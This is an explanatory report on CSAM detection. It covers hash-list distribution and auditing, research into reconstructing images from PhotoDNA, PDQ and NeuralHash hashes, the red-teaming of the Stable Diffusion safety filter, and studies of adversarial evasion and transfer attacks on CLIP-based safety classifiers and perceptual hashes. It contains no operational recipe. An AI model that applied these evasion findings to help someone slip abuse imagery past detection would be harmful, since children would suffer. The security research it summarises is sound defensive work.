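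### Who holds the current lists

The 12.1 million hashes that NCMEC shared with 78 companies at the end of 2025 are only part of what it distributes. NCMEC's *CY 2023 Report to the Committees on Appropriations* (2024) describes four exchanges. At the end of 2023, the main one held 7.7 million hashes from NCMEC and 9.8 million from other child-protection organisations, and was open to 46 companies and 12 other bodies. A second, smaller exchange held 296,222 hashes of pictures that exploit children but may not be illegal. In a third, companies had shared 3.9 million PhotoDNA hashes with each other. The fourth covers images that young people have made of themselves.

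The totals can't be added together, because the same image may appear on several lists. The IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* announces an agreement that lets companies also get the charity's hashes through NCMEC. The IWF's own list has grown from just under 19,000 hashes in its first announcement, in 2015, to more than 3.2 million. Companies also contribute hashes, and by early 2025 Google had given NCMEC about 2.6 million.

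According to NCMEC's technical documentation, NCMEC gives each recipient a username and password, which the recipient can use to download every entry added or changed between two dates. An entry may include an image's MD5, SHA-1 and PhotoDNA hashes, a category, a date and the name of the organisation that submitted it. Every member of the exchange can see an entry unless its contributor restricts access. If a contributor withdraws an entry, members learn of the withdrawal the next time they request updates, and each must remove the entry from its own copy. A wrong entry may therefore remain in use at companies that have neglected their updates.

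American law lets NCMEC give companies these hashes only so that they can stop the sexual exploitation of children online, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258C*. Police may use them only to investigate such crimes and to protect people from further abuse. These rules limit how honest recipients use a list, but they can't prevent an intruder from copying it.

Copies might also be found outside the 78 companies. Cellebrite, which makes software for examining suspects' phones, has built NCMEC's list into one of its products, according to *Using the NCMEC Hash Value List*, an article by Barnhart and another Cellebrite employee. They put the list at about ten million files and say that examiners can now search for all of them by ticking a box. This should spare investigators a lot of distressing work, but the article does not explain how Cellebrite protects the list. Hawkes, Weinert and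 colleagues (2024) report in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* that they obtained the PhotoDNA program, which was also meant to be secret, from forensic software.

### Errors in the lists

In 2023 NCMEC hired Concentrix to audit its list, apparently the first outside audit of any CSAM hash list. Concentrix (2024) checked 538,922 images and videos and found problems with 59, or about one in 9,100. Its moderators decided that 50 did not meet the federal definition of child pornography and that five were cartoons. They could not tell whether two others showed a child or an adult, and another two were damaged videos that would not play. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days.

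That is a very low error rate, but the moderators must have worked fast. Nine of them reviewed every file twice in eight weeks, or about 3,000 reviews per person per day. They spent 40% to 65% of their working week looking at content, so in an eight-hour day they would have had an average of four to six seconds per review, and most of the files were videos. Many abuse images are obvious at a glance, but six seconds is not long to judge the age of an older teenager.

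It is also unclear how much of the list Concentrix covered. About three weeks after the audit ended, NCMEC counted 7.7 million of its own hashes, 14 times the number of files Concentrix had checked. Concentrix may have checked one example from each group of nearly identical files, but it does not explain the difference in its report. If the error rate were the same across all 7.7 million, about 840 entries would be wrong.

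NCMEC's own audit in 2023 found a bigger mistake in the other direction. About 75,000 hashes, or about a fifth of the list of exploitative but possibly legal pictures, belonged on the main CSAM list, and NCMEC moved them there. Only 18 companies used the smaller list, so others would have missed these images unless they had the hashes from another source.

Not all lists go through three reviews like NCMEC's. For *Beyond Accuracy*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Rottier (2025) interviewed organisations that keep hash databases and found that some rely on a single reviewer. Rottier also had two members of the Dutch police classify 2,031 possibly illegal items. They agreed on 89.4% when they worked independently, and on 97.1% when they could see earlier votes. Seeing those votes may have alerted them to something they would have missed, or they may just have deferred to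 a colleague.

This matters for NCMEC, whose second reviewer has to agree with the first before a senior manager gives final approval. If the later reviewers know what the first one decided, three reviews provide less protection than three independent judgements would. Concentrix's moderators worked independently, which makes their low error count more reassuring.

A false positive can come from a mistake in the list or a mistake in matching. In 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC almost 1.1 million reports about material that it had scanned before using the material to train AI models, and it later decided that 99.6% of the reports were false positives. A matching threshold that was too loose could have caused this even if every entry on the list was correct.

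### What a stolen list would reveal

An offender with a stolen hash list could check a collection against it. The MD5 entries would identify exact copies, and the PhotoDNA entries, used with the leaked program, would also identify resized ones. The offender could then share the unlisted pictures, although a classifier might still catch them.

The dates and names in NCMEC's entries could make a leak worse. Someone who had shared a picture with only a few people might use these details to work out when and where it was discovered, and so which account or contact was no longer safe. The categories would also reveal something about a particular child's abuse to anyone who could match the entry to a picture.

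A stolen copy would gradually become less useful as the list grew. The IWF added 317,101 entries in 2025, about a tenth of its total, so an offender relying on a copy from the start of that year would have assumed that many listed images were not on the list.

A leaked hash list would be less useful for exposing wrong entries than the leaked address lists were. A journalist could hash lawful pictures, such as political cartoons, and check whether any were listed, but this would only catch mistakes that somebody had thought to look for.

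### Turning a hash back into a picture

A perceptual hash reveals something about its picture but is far too small to hold all of it. A PhotoDNA hash has 1,152 bits, whereas even a grayscale thumbnail of 100 by 100 pixels normally takes 80,000. Researchers who try to invert hashes therefore train a neural network on many pictures and their hashes. Given a new hash, the network produces a picture that plausibly fits it, filling in the missing details from what it learned in training. This makes it hard to know how much of a convincing result came from the hash.

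Microsoft had said that nobody could recreate an image from a PhotoDNA hash. In a 2019 study with the company, Nadeem and colleagues also concluded that machine learning could not reliably classify pictures from their hashes. Athalye challenged this in 2021 by training networks to reconstruct images from their hashes, using celebrity portraits, photographs of everyday scenes and 100,000 pictures from Reddit. Even the network trained on everyday scenes could produce a recognisable outline of a face. The Reddit network sometimes added traces of the "image unavailable" notice, which was common in its training data, so some of its output did not come from the hash.

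Athalye described the results as thumbnail quality but gave no numerical score. Athalye picked most of the published examples partly because they had worked well, though five were random. The examples show that a PhotoDNA hash can reveal the rough contents of a picture, but not how often it does.

Hawkes and colleagues later attacked PDQ and NeuralHash as well as PhotoDNA. They trained on only 1,000 celebrity portraits and used a graphics processor from 2015 to show that an attacker would not need expensive equipment. The resulting faces often had about the right shape and length of hair. To score them, the researchers hashed each reconstruction and its original and counted the matching bits. They wrote that even a score of 50% meant they had recovered half of the image's features.

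That is a mistake. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, two unrelated pictures will both have a 0 in a given position a quarter of the time and both have a 1 another quarter of the time, so they will agree on

¼ + ¼ = ½

of their bits by chance. The faces reconstructed from PDQ hashes scored 54.8% when the researchers used PDQ to compare them with the originals. This is less than a tenth of the way from chance to a perfect score. The true starting point may be higher than 50%, because celebrity portraits tend to look alike, and Hawkes and colleagues do not report how well two different celebrities match.

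Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tried to reconstruct handwritten digits, celebrity portraits and a more varied set of photographs, and scored the results by structural similarity, which compares the patterns of light and dark in two pictures and gives 1 if they are identical. The table lists their averages beside the bit agreement from the earlier study, with PDQ as the measure.

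| Hash function | Length in bits | Bit agreement, faces | Structural similarity, faces | Structural similarity, varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 | 61.3% | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| PDQ | 256 | 54.8% | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 53.2% | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The two studies agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. In both, PhotoDNA revealed the most, as one would expect from the longest hash. On Hawkes and colleagues' other two measures, NeuralHash revealed more than PDQ, so their order is less certain. Madden and colleagues had some success reconstructing faces, but could not match the reconstructions to the right people. They got nothing meaningful from the varied photographs.

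They wrongly argued that Athalye had been misled by using only celebrity portraits; Athalye also used the other two collections. Their own failures are also weaker evidence than a success would be, because they tried only one kind of network, trained in one way, and another might recover more. Deryck and colleagues have since recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA hashes using their mathematical description of the function.

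None of these researchers tested abuse images, for legal and ethical reasons. Such images may resemble each other more than a general collection of photographs does, in which case the results for varied photographs understate the risk.

Madden and colleagues suggested protecting hashes by changing some of their bits at random. When they changed a tenth of the bits, the average scores for varied photographs stayed the same. Changing more made the PhotoDNA reconstructions worse, but would also make genuine copies harder for the tool to recognise.

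### What inversion means for victims

The dispute matters most for people who submit hashes of their own pictures. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people hash an intimate image of themselves taken before they turned 18, without uploading it. NCMEC then gives the hash to participating platforms so they can look for copies. In 2025 NCMEC received more than 130,000 requests, covering over 273,000 images and videos. StopNCII, a similar service for adults, was protecting two million images by late 2025, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025).

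Take It Down uses PDQ, and its website stated that nobody could reverse engineer an image from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 to say that this was untrue, but received no reply. The researchers advised people to submit a picture only if it was already online or they had serious reasons to think somebody would soon post it.

The promise was too strong, but the advice seems overcautious given how little the researchers recovered from PDQ. Their exception would cover most teenagers who are being blackmailed, but not someone who is afraid of what a former partner might do and has no specific threat to point to. For that person, having the real picture published is probably a much greater danger than a blurred face that strangers could not recognise.

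A leak of the Take It Down list could harm people even if nobody reconstructed images from the hashes. A blackmailer who already has the picture could calculate its hash, find it on the list and learn that the victim had asked for help.

Hawkes and colleagues recommend treating perceptual hashes almost as carefully as the original images. Whether a hash counts as personal data under European data-protection law may depend on what else its holder knows, because the law covers information about people who can be identified indirectly. Police can often connect a listed image to a named victim, and so can a blackmailer who knows the person in it. A small web host that receives only the hashes usually can't, but someone who steals its copy may be able to, so the host has good reason to protect the list as if it were personal data.

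## Image-safety classifiers published for anyone to download

Child-protection organisations try to keep their hash lists private, but many makers of image classifiers publish the whole trained model online, including its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Most of these public classifiers look for nudity, sex or violence rather than CSAM. *KidsNanny* (2026), which presents a new filter for protecting children, names six that anyone can download and run on their own computer.

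### The Stable Diffusion filter

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run on their own computers, with a filter meant to block explicit pictures. The developers published the filter's code but not the names of the concepts it was built to detect. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how the filter operated and what those concepts were.

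The filter used CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and a picture's embedding should resemble that of a fitting caption. A filter can therefore look for nudity by comparing pictures with the embedding of the word, without storing any example photographs. Stable Diffusion's developers stored the embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts and compared every new picture with each one. If u and v are the two embeddings, their similarity is

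s = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that a concept was (1, 0) and a picture (3, 4). The similarity would be 3 ÷ (1 × 5) = 0.6. The filter would block the picture if the concept's threshold were 0.5, and show it if the threshold were 0.7. Each concept had its own threshold. The developers also stored three "special care" concepts, and if a picture resembled any of these, the filter lowered the other 17 thresholds and became stricter.

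Hiding the names failed because there were few plausible candidates, which is also why hashing failed to hide the German blocklist. Rando and colleagues tried likely words and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The three special care concepts described children. After publishing, the researchers learned that a plain list of the concepts was already online, in a little-noticed repository belonging to LAION, a non-profit that publishes data for training AI models.

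The filter did not check for violence or gore at all, including violence against children, because the special care concepts only made it stricter about sexual content. It was also unreliable at blocking sexual content, and one explicit request got past it about half the time. Yet it blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. When the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman, it blocked none. They traced the error to CLIP, whose embeddings for pictures of Trump were close to one of the forbidden concepts.

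The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to spare users from reading explicit words. That aim was reasonable, but the secrecy kept people who built apps on Stable Diffusion from seeing that the filter did not screen for violence. App builders were the ones who needed to know, since anyone running the generator at home could delete the filter.

### What a published classifier gives away

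A person who downloads a classifier gets its whole decision rule, so they can calculate a picture's score and compare it with the threshold before uploading it. This tells them whether the picture will be flagged, unless the operator has retrained the model or chosen a different threshold. The people who extracted NeuralHash could not predict whether a picture would be flagged, because they had the hash function but not Apple's list of hashes.

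Crafting a false match against a hash-matching system takes a listed image or its hash, but an attacker with a published classifier can craft one without either. The difference matters less for evasion, which doesn't require the list in either case.

A classifier contains no list of catalogued images, so an offender can't use it to learn which pictures investigators already know about.

### Many names, one base

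Attackers don't always need the exact model an operator uses, because attacks often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one model also fools another. Models trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same clues, including misleading ones, and the overlap is greater when they share a base model. Training an image model from scratch is expensive, so makers often take CLIP and train only a small classifier on top of its embeddings. If someone alters a picture so that its CLIP embedding is wrong, every classifier that relies on that embedding gets the same faulty input.

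Many image-safety classifiers rely on CLIP. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of such classifiers, found that most of the conventional ones it tested used CLIP, as did LLaVA, a chatbot-style model that can also judge pictures. LAION's nudity detector uses a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, according to *SafeVision* (2025). The same version underlies Q16, a classifier for disturbing images that researchers still used in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (November 2026). An operator that installed both might wrongly think it had two independent checks. NudeNet, another popular nudity detector, has its own network and would be a better second check in this respect.

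Each maker has a good reason to choose CLIP, however. In *UnsafeBench*, the classifiers that used it were harder to fool than NudeNet, a smaller network trained from scratch. A strong base makes attacks harder, but when many classifiers share it, a successful attack may defeat more of them. The conventional classifiers were still not very hard to fool. Under attack, they correctly judged only 30% to 51% of real-world pictures and 29% to 44% of AI-generated ones.

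Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, measured how much an attacker can do with the base alone. They tested LAION's nudity detector on 1,000 images from a public collection of pornographic and ordinary pictures. It normally caught 99.6% of the unsafe ones. The researchers then altered the pictures using only the public CLIP model, as an attacker would have to if LAION had kept the classifier on top of it secret. The detector caught 28.2%, so the attack defeated it on about

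(99.6 − 28.2) ÷ 99.6 ≈ 72%

of the pictures it had previously caught. With access to the whole detector, they reduced the catch to zero. Keeping the top layer secret would therefore have saved little more than a quarter of the detections. Crafted false matches transferred too: the share of safe pictures that the detector correctly passed fell from 98.2% to 13.1%.

Broader evidence on transfer comes from studies of detectors for AI-generated pictures and deepfakes. These detectors assess how a picture was made, not whether its content is acceptable, so the results may not apply exactly to safety classifiers. *RAID* (2025) tested seven detectors on 5,000 pictures and scored each by how often it rated a random AI-generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%. Three of the detectors used CLIP, and an attack made against one of them cut the scores of the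 other two by 78% to 95%, far below the level of guessing. The scores of the four detectors without CLIP fell by 4% to 52%.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors to separate the causes of transfer, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of earlier training and five sets of training pictures. They attacked 2,000 manipulated images. With one attack method, the success rate was 22 percentage points higher when the source and target detectors shared a network design. With another, sharing the earlier training or the final training pictures mattered most, adding 21 and 19 points respectively.

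An attack made against a single randomly chosen detector usually failed on the others, succeeding on average 7% of the time with one method and 20% with the other. But an attacker can prepare many versions of a picture. For 64% of the images that a detector normally caught, at least one version got past it, even though Mamede and colleagues excluded versions made with that detector's network design or its full set of fake training pictures. The 64% figure is close to a worst case, because the attacker would not know which version worked without trying them on the real service, which is risky if the picture is illegal.

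Transfer can also fail almost completely. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used two sets of 100 everyday photographs to craft false matches against four downloadable models that screen pictures and text for AI chatbots. These worked 76% to 86% of the time against the model they were made for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time against the other three. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' different image-reading components. Two of the models, LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, came from the same project, so a shared maker or brand name doesn't necessarily mean shared weaknesses. However, Shi and colleagues assumed an attacker who wanted to disrupt a competitor without harming their own service and so had no reason to make the attack transfer, and an attacker who did want it to transfer might do better.

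### The case for publishing

Small operators gain the most from a downloadable classifier because they can check their users' pictures without applying for access, paying a fee or sending the pictures to another company. The non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) promotes this approach. It launched in February 2025 with $28 million, and its founding partners included Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* appears alongside announcements of many models that companies have since made openly available, including Shieldstral, a text and image classifier from the French company Mistral.

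Publication also lets outsiders check what a maker claims. Google gave ShieldGemma 2, one of its open classifiers, a score of 64.2% on a set of sexual images. The score combines how many unsafe pictures the classifier catches with how many of its flags are right. *KidsNanny* measured 76.7% for the same classifier. Differences in the test pictures, settings or wording of the instructions may explain the gap, but anyone can rerun the test. Nobody outside the Home Office could test its classifier of Islamic State videos in this way.

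Outsiders can sometimes fix the weaknesses they find. Croce and colleagues retrained CLIP to resist attacks and used it to build their own nudity detector. It caught 98.4% of unsafe pictures when they were unaltered and 82.8% under attack, compared with 28.2% under attack for LAION's detector. But it also wrongly flagged 7.8% of safe, unaltered pictures, against 1.8% for LAION's. That rate may be acceptable for cleaning up training data, which is what LAION used its detector for, but a social network could not review so many flags.

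A fix only helps operators who install it, and nobody can recall the old copies. The original maker also may not respond. Stable Diffusion's developers acknowledged that their filter was far from perfect, but several sections of its public information page, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion Safety Checker*, still contain only the words "More information needed".

ROOST argues in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, which accompanied OpenAI's release of the open text classifier gpt-oss-safeguard, that closed systems "concentrate risk". This is true in the sense that only the supplier can find and correct their faults. But open systems also concentrate risk if most of them rely on the same public base, and attackers can practise on them without anyone noticing. The argument for openness is strongest when the people a classifier is meant to stop have little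 reason to evade it, such as app users who would rather not see nudity by accident, and much weaker for CSAM.

### The classifiers that stay closed

ROOST and its partners seem to accept this distinction in practice. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes free, open software that any organisation can use to review flagged material and report CSAM to NCMEC. But Coop connects to detection tools whose makers control access, including Google's Content Safety API, the classifier that ranks images for reviewers. It doesn't contain an open CSAM classifier.

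In November 2026 OpenAI added its own CSAM classifier. OpenAI had published gpt-oss-safeguard for anyone to download, but it offers this classifier only through its servers, free, to organisations it has approved. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC because the material is so sensitive. Coop gives small operators the software for both tasks, but they still need someone to review the images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at one early user, the AI company fal, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

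Thorn, an American child-protection charity, also restricts its classifier, which it sells as part of Safer. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026) reports that 86 companies used its CSAM detection products in the first half of the year. According to Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection*, customers can choose a self-hosted version. That keeps more of their users' data on their own machines, but if the classifier runs there too, Thorn has to trust each self-hosting customer with a copy, as Microsoft did with PhotoDNA.

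The training data is one reason developers keep these models closed. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, and OpenAI could train on real cases only because NCMEC gave it controlled access to them. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* describes how some developers avoid the problem by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. They could publish such a classifier more easily, but it may miss abuse images that do not show the child's face or explicit nudity. It would also inherit the weaknesses of its parts. If it flagged only pictures that both models recognised, and the nudity detector was public, an attacker could defeat the whole classifier by practising on their own copy of that detector.

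The risk of evasion is another good reason to keep a classifier closed, whether or not it was the deciding one. Customers of OpenAI's hosted classifier have only black-box access, and OpenAI can watch for suspicious patterns of use. Croce and colleagues' results suggest that this protection would be much weaker if a closed classifier used an unmodified public base model, because an attacker could develop attacks on the base model instead.

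None of this requires makers to hide how well their classifiers perform. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that companies have feared criticism and legal liability if they disclosed their classifiers' failures. OpenAI nevertheless published a model card, a document that describes a model's training, performance and limitations, and ROOST calls it the first for any CSAM classifier. The card reveals that the main detection signal caught only 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It was therefore between two and a half and four times as likely to miss them. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers are better or worse, since their makers publish no such figures. (One of the five, Camille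 François, works for ROOST, which helps distribute OpenAI's classifier, but they don't play down its failures.)

OpenAI found this bias without giving outsiders the weights, so a maker can disclose errors without giving attackers a copy to practise on. But outsiders have to rely on the maker to choose the tests and report the results honestly. On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced that Rebecca Portnoff would lead independent research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. This research could reduce that reliance if the companies cooperate.

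## How often detection is evaded: laboratory tests and field evidence

Researchers outside the companies can rarely test detection tools on real abuse images, so they measure evasion on ordinary photographs. The evasion rates they report range from almost zero to almost 100 percent, sometimes for the same tool. Figures from live services cover real abuse images, but only those that someone detected.

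### Attacks in the laboratory

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five hash functions, including Meta's PDQ but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. They had black-box access and could hash pictures as often as they liked. They made 10,000 attempts to evade each function and failed with only one image, on one function.

They also made 50 altered versions of each of 100 images. The hashes of these versions differed from each other by about the matching threshold, so adding one altered copy to a hash list would probably not help catch the next.

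*Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on PhotoDNA and PDQ and concludes that existing perceptual hashes are probably not robust enough for encrypted services. To create false matches, the researchers took 30 pairs of unrelated photographs and altered one of each pair until its hash was close to the other's. This worked for all 30 pairs with PDQ and for 17 with PhotoDNA. With so few pairs, the true rate for PhotoDNA could plausibly be from 39% to 73%.

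Madden and colleagues, whose attempts to invert hashes mostly failed, also tried to evade detection and to create false matches, using 100 photographs. None of the attempts at false matches succeeded. Their best evasion attacks worked on 1% of images for PDQ, 28% for NeuralHash and 92% for PhotoDNA. They concluded that all three were notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the PhotoDNA result.

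The table adds a study of accidental errors by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who altered nothing to cause their false matches.

| Study | Access | Hash functions | Images | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Black-box, up to millions of trials per image | PDQ and four others | 10,000 attempts per function, no faces | Hash further from the original's than the matching threshold | Evasion in over 99.9% of attempts |
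| Prokos and colleagues | Black-box, up to millions of trials per image | PhotoDNA, PDQ | 30 pairs | False match as close as a baseline the researchers set | PhotoDNA 17 of 30, PDQ 30 of 30 |
| Madden and colleagues | Black-box, about 5,000 trials per image | PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash | 100 | Evasion: at least 30% of the hash's bits changed. False match: under 10% of bits different. Strict limit on image damage for both | Evasion up to 92%, 1% and 28%; false matches 0% |
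| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel | Black-box, no attack | NeuralHash, PhotoDNA | 202,599 portraits and as many pictures without people | Different pictures with the same hash, or close hashes for PhotoDNA | NeuralHash 12 false matches; PhotoDNA 1 or 32, depending on the threshold; none without people |

### Why the attacks disagree

The studies differ most in the number of trials. In each trial, the attacker hashes one version of a picture and checks the result. Madden and colleagues stopped after about 5,000 trials per image, partly because their copies of the programs were slow. They put the number at up to 8 million for Jain and colleagues, and at 600,000 to 2 million for Prokos and colleagues' false matches.

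PhotoDNA's developers wanted it to hash 500 images a second. At that speed 5,000 trials take ten seconds, and 8 million take

8,000,000 ÷ 500 = 16,000 seconds,

or about four and a half hours. An offender who has the program can easily leave it running overnight. On a live service, even 5,000 trials would be reckless. Madden and colleagues' limit is therefore generous for an attacker who has to use the service and far too low for one who has the program, as anyone could for all three of these tools by the end of 2021. The number of trials now matters little for PhotoDNA, since Deryck and colleagues' white-box attacks take seconds or minutes.

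The researchers also allowed different amounts of damage to the picture. Madden and colleagues rejected any image that differed too much from the original. Prokos and colleagues accepted about twice as much damage when evading PhotoDNA, and about four times as much when crafting false matches for PDQ. Jain and colleagues' attack would still have worked on 73.4% of images under the stricter limit, even at the loosest PDQ threshold they tried. The limit on damage therefore explains only part of the gap between Jain and colleagues' PDQ result and Madden and colleagues' 1%, and the number of trials probably explains most of the rest.

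How much visible damage to an image an attacker can accept depends on the purpose. Someone trading abuse images may not mind a degraded copy, but damage is more of a problem in an image crafted to trigger a false match, because it has to look innocent to the victim who receives it.

Differences in threshold explain little of the disagreement over how easily PDQ can be evaded. For evasion to count, Jain and colleagues required more than 70, 85 or 90 of the hash's 256 bits to change, and Madden and colleagues required 30%, or about 77 bits. Thresholds matter a great deal for false matches, however. Madden and colleagues required fewer than 10% of the bits to differ from the target's, whereas the successes they quote from Prokos and colleagues allowed up to 30%.

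Counting bits is also a poor way to judge evasion of PhotoDNA. Suppose that an alteration changes each of the 144 numbers in a hash by 3. On average about three of the eight bits in each number will flip, or 37.5% of the whole hash, which Madden and colleagues would count as a success. But the straight-line distance between the two hashes, which is what operators usually go by, is only

√(144 × 3²) = 36,

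and earlier researchers recommended a threshold of 150 to 175. An operator using either would still see a match. Some of the 92% may therefore be images that a real service would have caught.

Madden and colleagues also tried their random bit changes as a defence against evasion. Changing a tenth of the bits cut their best result against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%, and their best against NeuralHash from 28% to 2%. They reused their earlier attacks, so an attacker who designed one to overcome the defence might do better.

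### Whether a looser threshold would help

An operator could try to stop evasion by accepting more distant matches, but this would also produce more false alarms. Jain and colleagues estimated how many there would be on WhatsApp, whose users shared 4.5 billion images a day in 2017, if each image were checked against a list of 100,000 hashes. At the strictest of their three PDQ thresholds, the tool would wrongly flag about a million images a day. At the middle threshold it would wrongly flag 130 million, and at the loosest 1.6 billion, more than a third of all images shared.

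They argue that thresholds loose enough to make their attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images wrongly a day. That is true only at the loosest setting, and only for three of the five functions. Their results support a stronger conclusion, because the attack worked at every setting, although looser thresholds forced them to change the images more visibly.

The estimate of a million wrong flags a day at the strictest setting could be too low or too high. A longer list would produce more wrong flags. With 500,000 hashes instead of 100,000, PDQ's rate of wrong flags rose about fivefold, to 0.11%. If the rate kept rising in proportion, NCMEC's 12.1 million hashes would produce about 120 million wrong flags a day. But an operator could set a much tighter threshold. Jain and colleagues' strictest setting lets 27% of the bits differ, although many ordinary edits change less than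 10%, according to Madden and colleagues. A tighter threshold would produce far fewer wrong flags but make deliberate evasion even easier.

### Accidental matches between faces

NeuralHash produces 96-bit hashes, so there are 2⁹⁶ possible hashes. If it spread pictures evenly over all of them, any two different pictures would have a 1 in 2⁹⁶ chance of sharing a hash. But a collection of n pictures contains about n²/2 pairs, so an accidental match would become likely at around 2⁴⁸ pictures, or about 280 trillion.

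Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found the first pair of visibly different pictures with identical hashes after hashing about 2¹⁶ (roughly 70,000) unaltered celebrity portraits. After hashing all 202,599, they had found 12 such pairs.

They traced the problem to the hash's individual bits. On photographs without people, each bit was 1 about half the time, as it should be. On portraits, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and many bits were correlated with one another. Bits that are predictable, or that repeat information in other bits, do little to distinguish pictures. On portraits, NeuralHash performed about as well as an ideal 31-bit hash.

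Accidental matches are much less common among photographs of mixed subjects. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, tested NeuralHash, PDQ and several other functions on a million Flickr pictures. With NeuralHash and PDQ, the hashes of unrelated pictures differed in about half their bits on average, and no more than five pictures shared any one hash. The study left out PhotoDNA because Microsoft controls access to it.

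NeuralHash's misses were a bigger problem than its false matches. It missed 64.7% of the portraits that should have matched another portrait, because it gave them different hashes. Accepting near matches would have reduced this figure, and slight differences in pose may have inflated it, as in the PhotoDNA test. Even so, a tool can miss many images that nobody has tried to disguise.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold CSAM to help them test the functions on it, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted their paper. They expect that error rates may be somewhat lower on real abuse images than on the portraits they used.

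### Where "one in 50 billion" came from

The official false-match rate for PhotoDNA began as a design target. In 2008, a year before PhotoDNA was released, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid wrote that a detection tool should wrongly classify no more than one image in 50 billion as child pornography. They also wanted it to take less than two milliseconds per image and reveal nothing identifiable about the image's content. Farid's 2019 report gave the false-match rate without saying how it was obtained, and by 2023 the European Commission was presenting the target as a result of testing.

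Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the true rate is many orders of magnitude higher, but they do not compare like with like. They checked every portrait against every other, which is

202,599 × 202,598 ÷ 2 ≈ 20.5 billion comparisons,

and then reported the share of portraits that wrongly matched at least one other. That share rises with the size of the collection even if the tool stays the same.

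If the official figure counts comparisons, PhotoDNA's one false match in 20.5 billion at the stricter threshold is about two and a half times the official rate. A single error is weak evidence, because a tool that exactly met the official rate would make at least one false match in that many comparisons about a third of the time. At the looser threshold, PhotoDNA made 32 false matches in the same number of comparisons, or one in 640 million. That is nearly 80 times the official rate and much harder to attribute to chance.

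The wording from 2008 suggests that the target was meant to count images, and on that reading PhotoDNA does far worse. With NCMEC's 12.1 million hashes and the error rate at the stricter threshold, the chance that an innocent upload matches something is about

12,100,000 ÷ 20,500,000,000 ≈ 0.0006,

or one in 1,700, about 30 million times the target. At the looser threshold it would be one in 53. These are worst cases, because they assume that uploads resemble the listed images as closely as celebrity portraits resemble each other. A company that wrongly flagged one upload in 53 would soon notice. Real uploads are presumably more varied, and companies may also use stricter thresholds.

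The claim about comparisons could be tested. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 50 billion, a tester would need about 150 billion comparisons without a false match, which would mean comparing roughly 550,000 different pictures with one another. Testing a claim about images would take 150 billion pictures, and a computer hashing 500 a second would need nine and a half years to process them.

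Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also note that Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024, which they say is in line with their estimates. But that rate presumably counts the removed posts that Meta had to restore. If so, it is a share of flags rather than of all uploads, and it can't confirm an estimate of how often innocent pictures match.

### What the report totals leave out

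The number of reports to NCMEC did not collapse after the PhotoDNA program leaked in 2021, as it might have if the leak had made known-image matching useless. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, according to the American anti-pornography group Fight the New Drug. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024, but NCMEC warned that this did not mean less abuse, and pointed to changes in how companies report, including a new way to bundle reports about the same viral material. In 2025 NCMEC received 21.3 million reports.

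Just over 300 companies submitted reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the reports. A policy change at one of the five could therefore hide any effect of evasion on the rest. The 2025 total also includes Amazon's reports about AI training data, which did not come from people sharing images.

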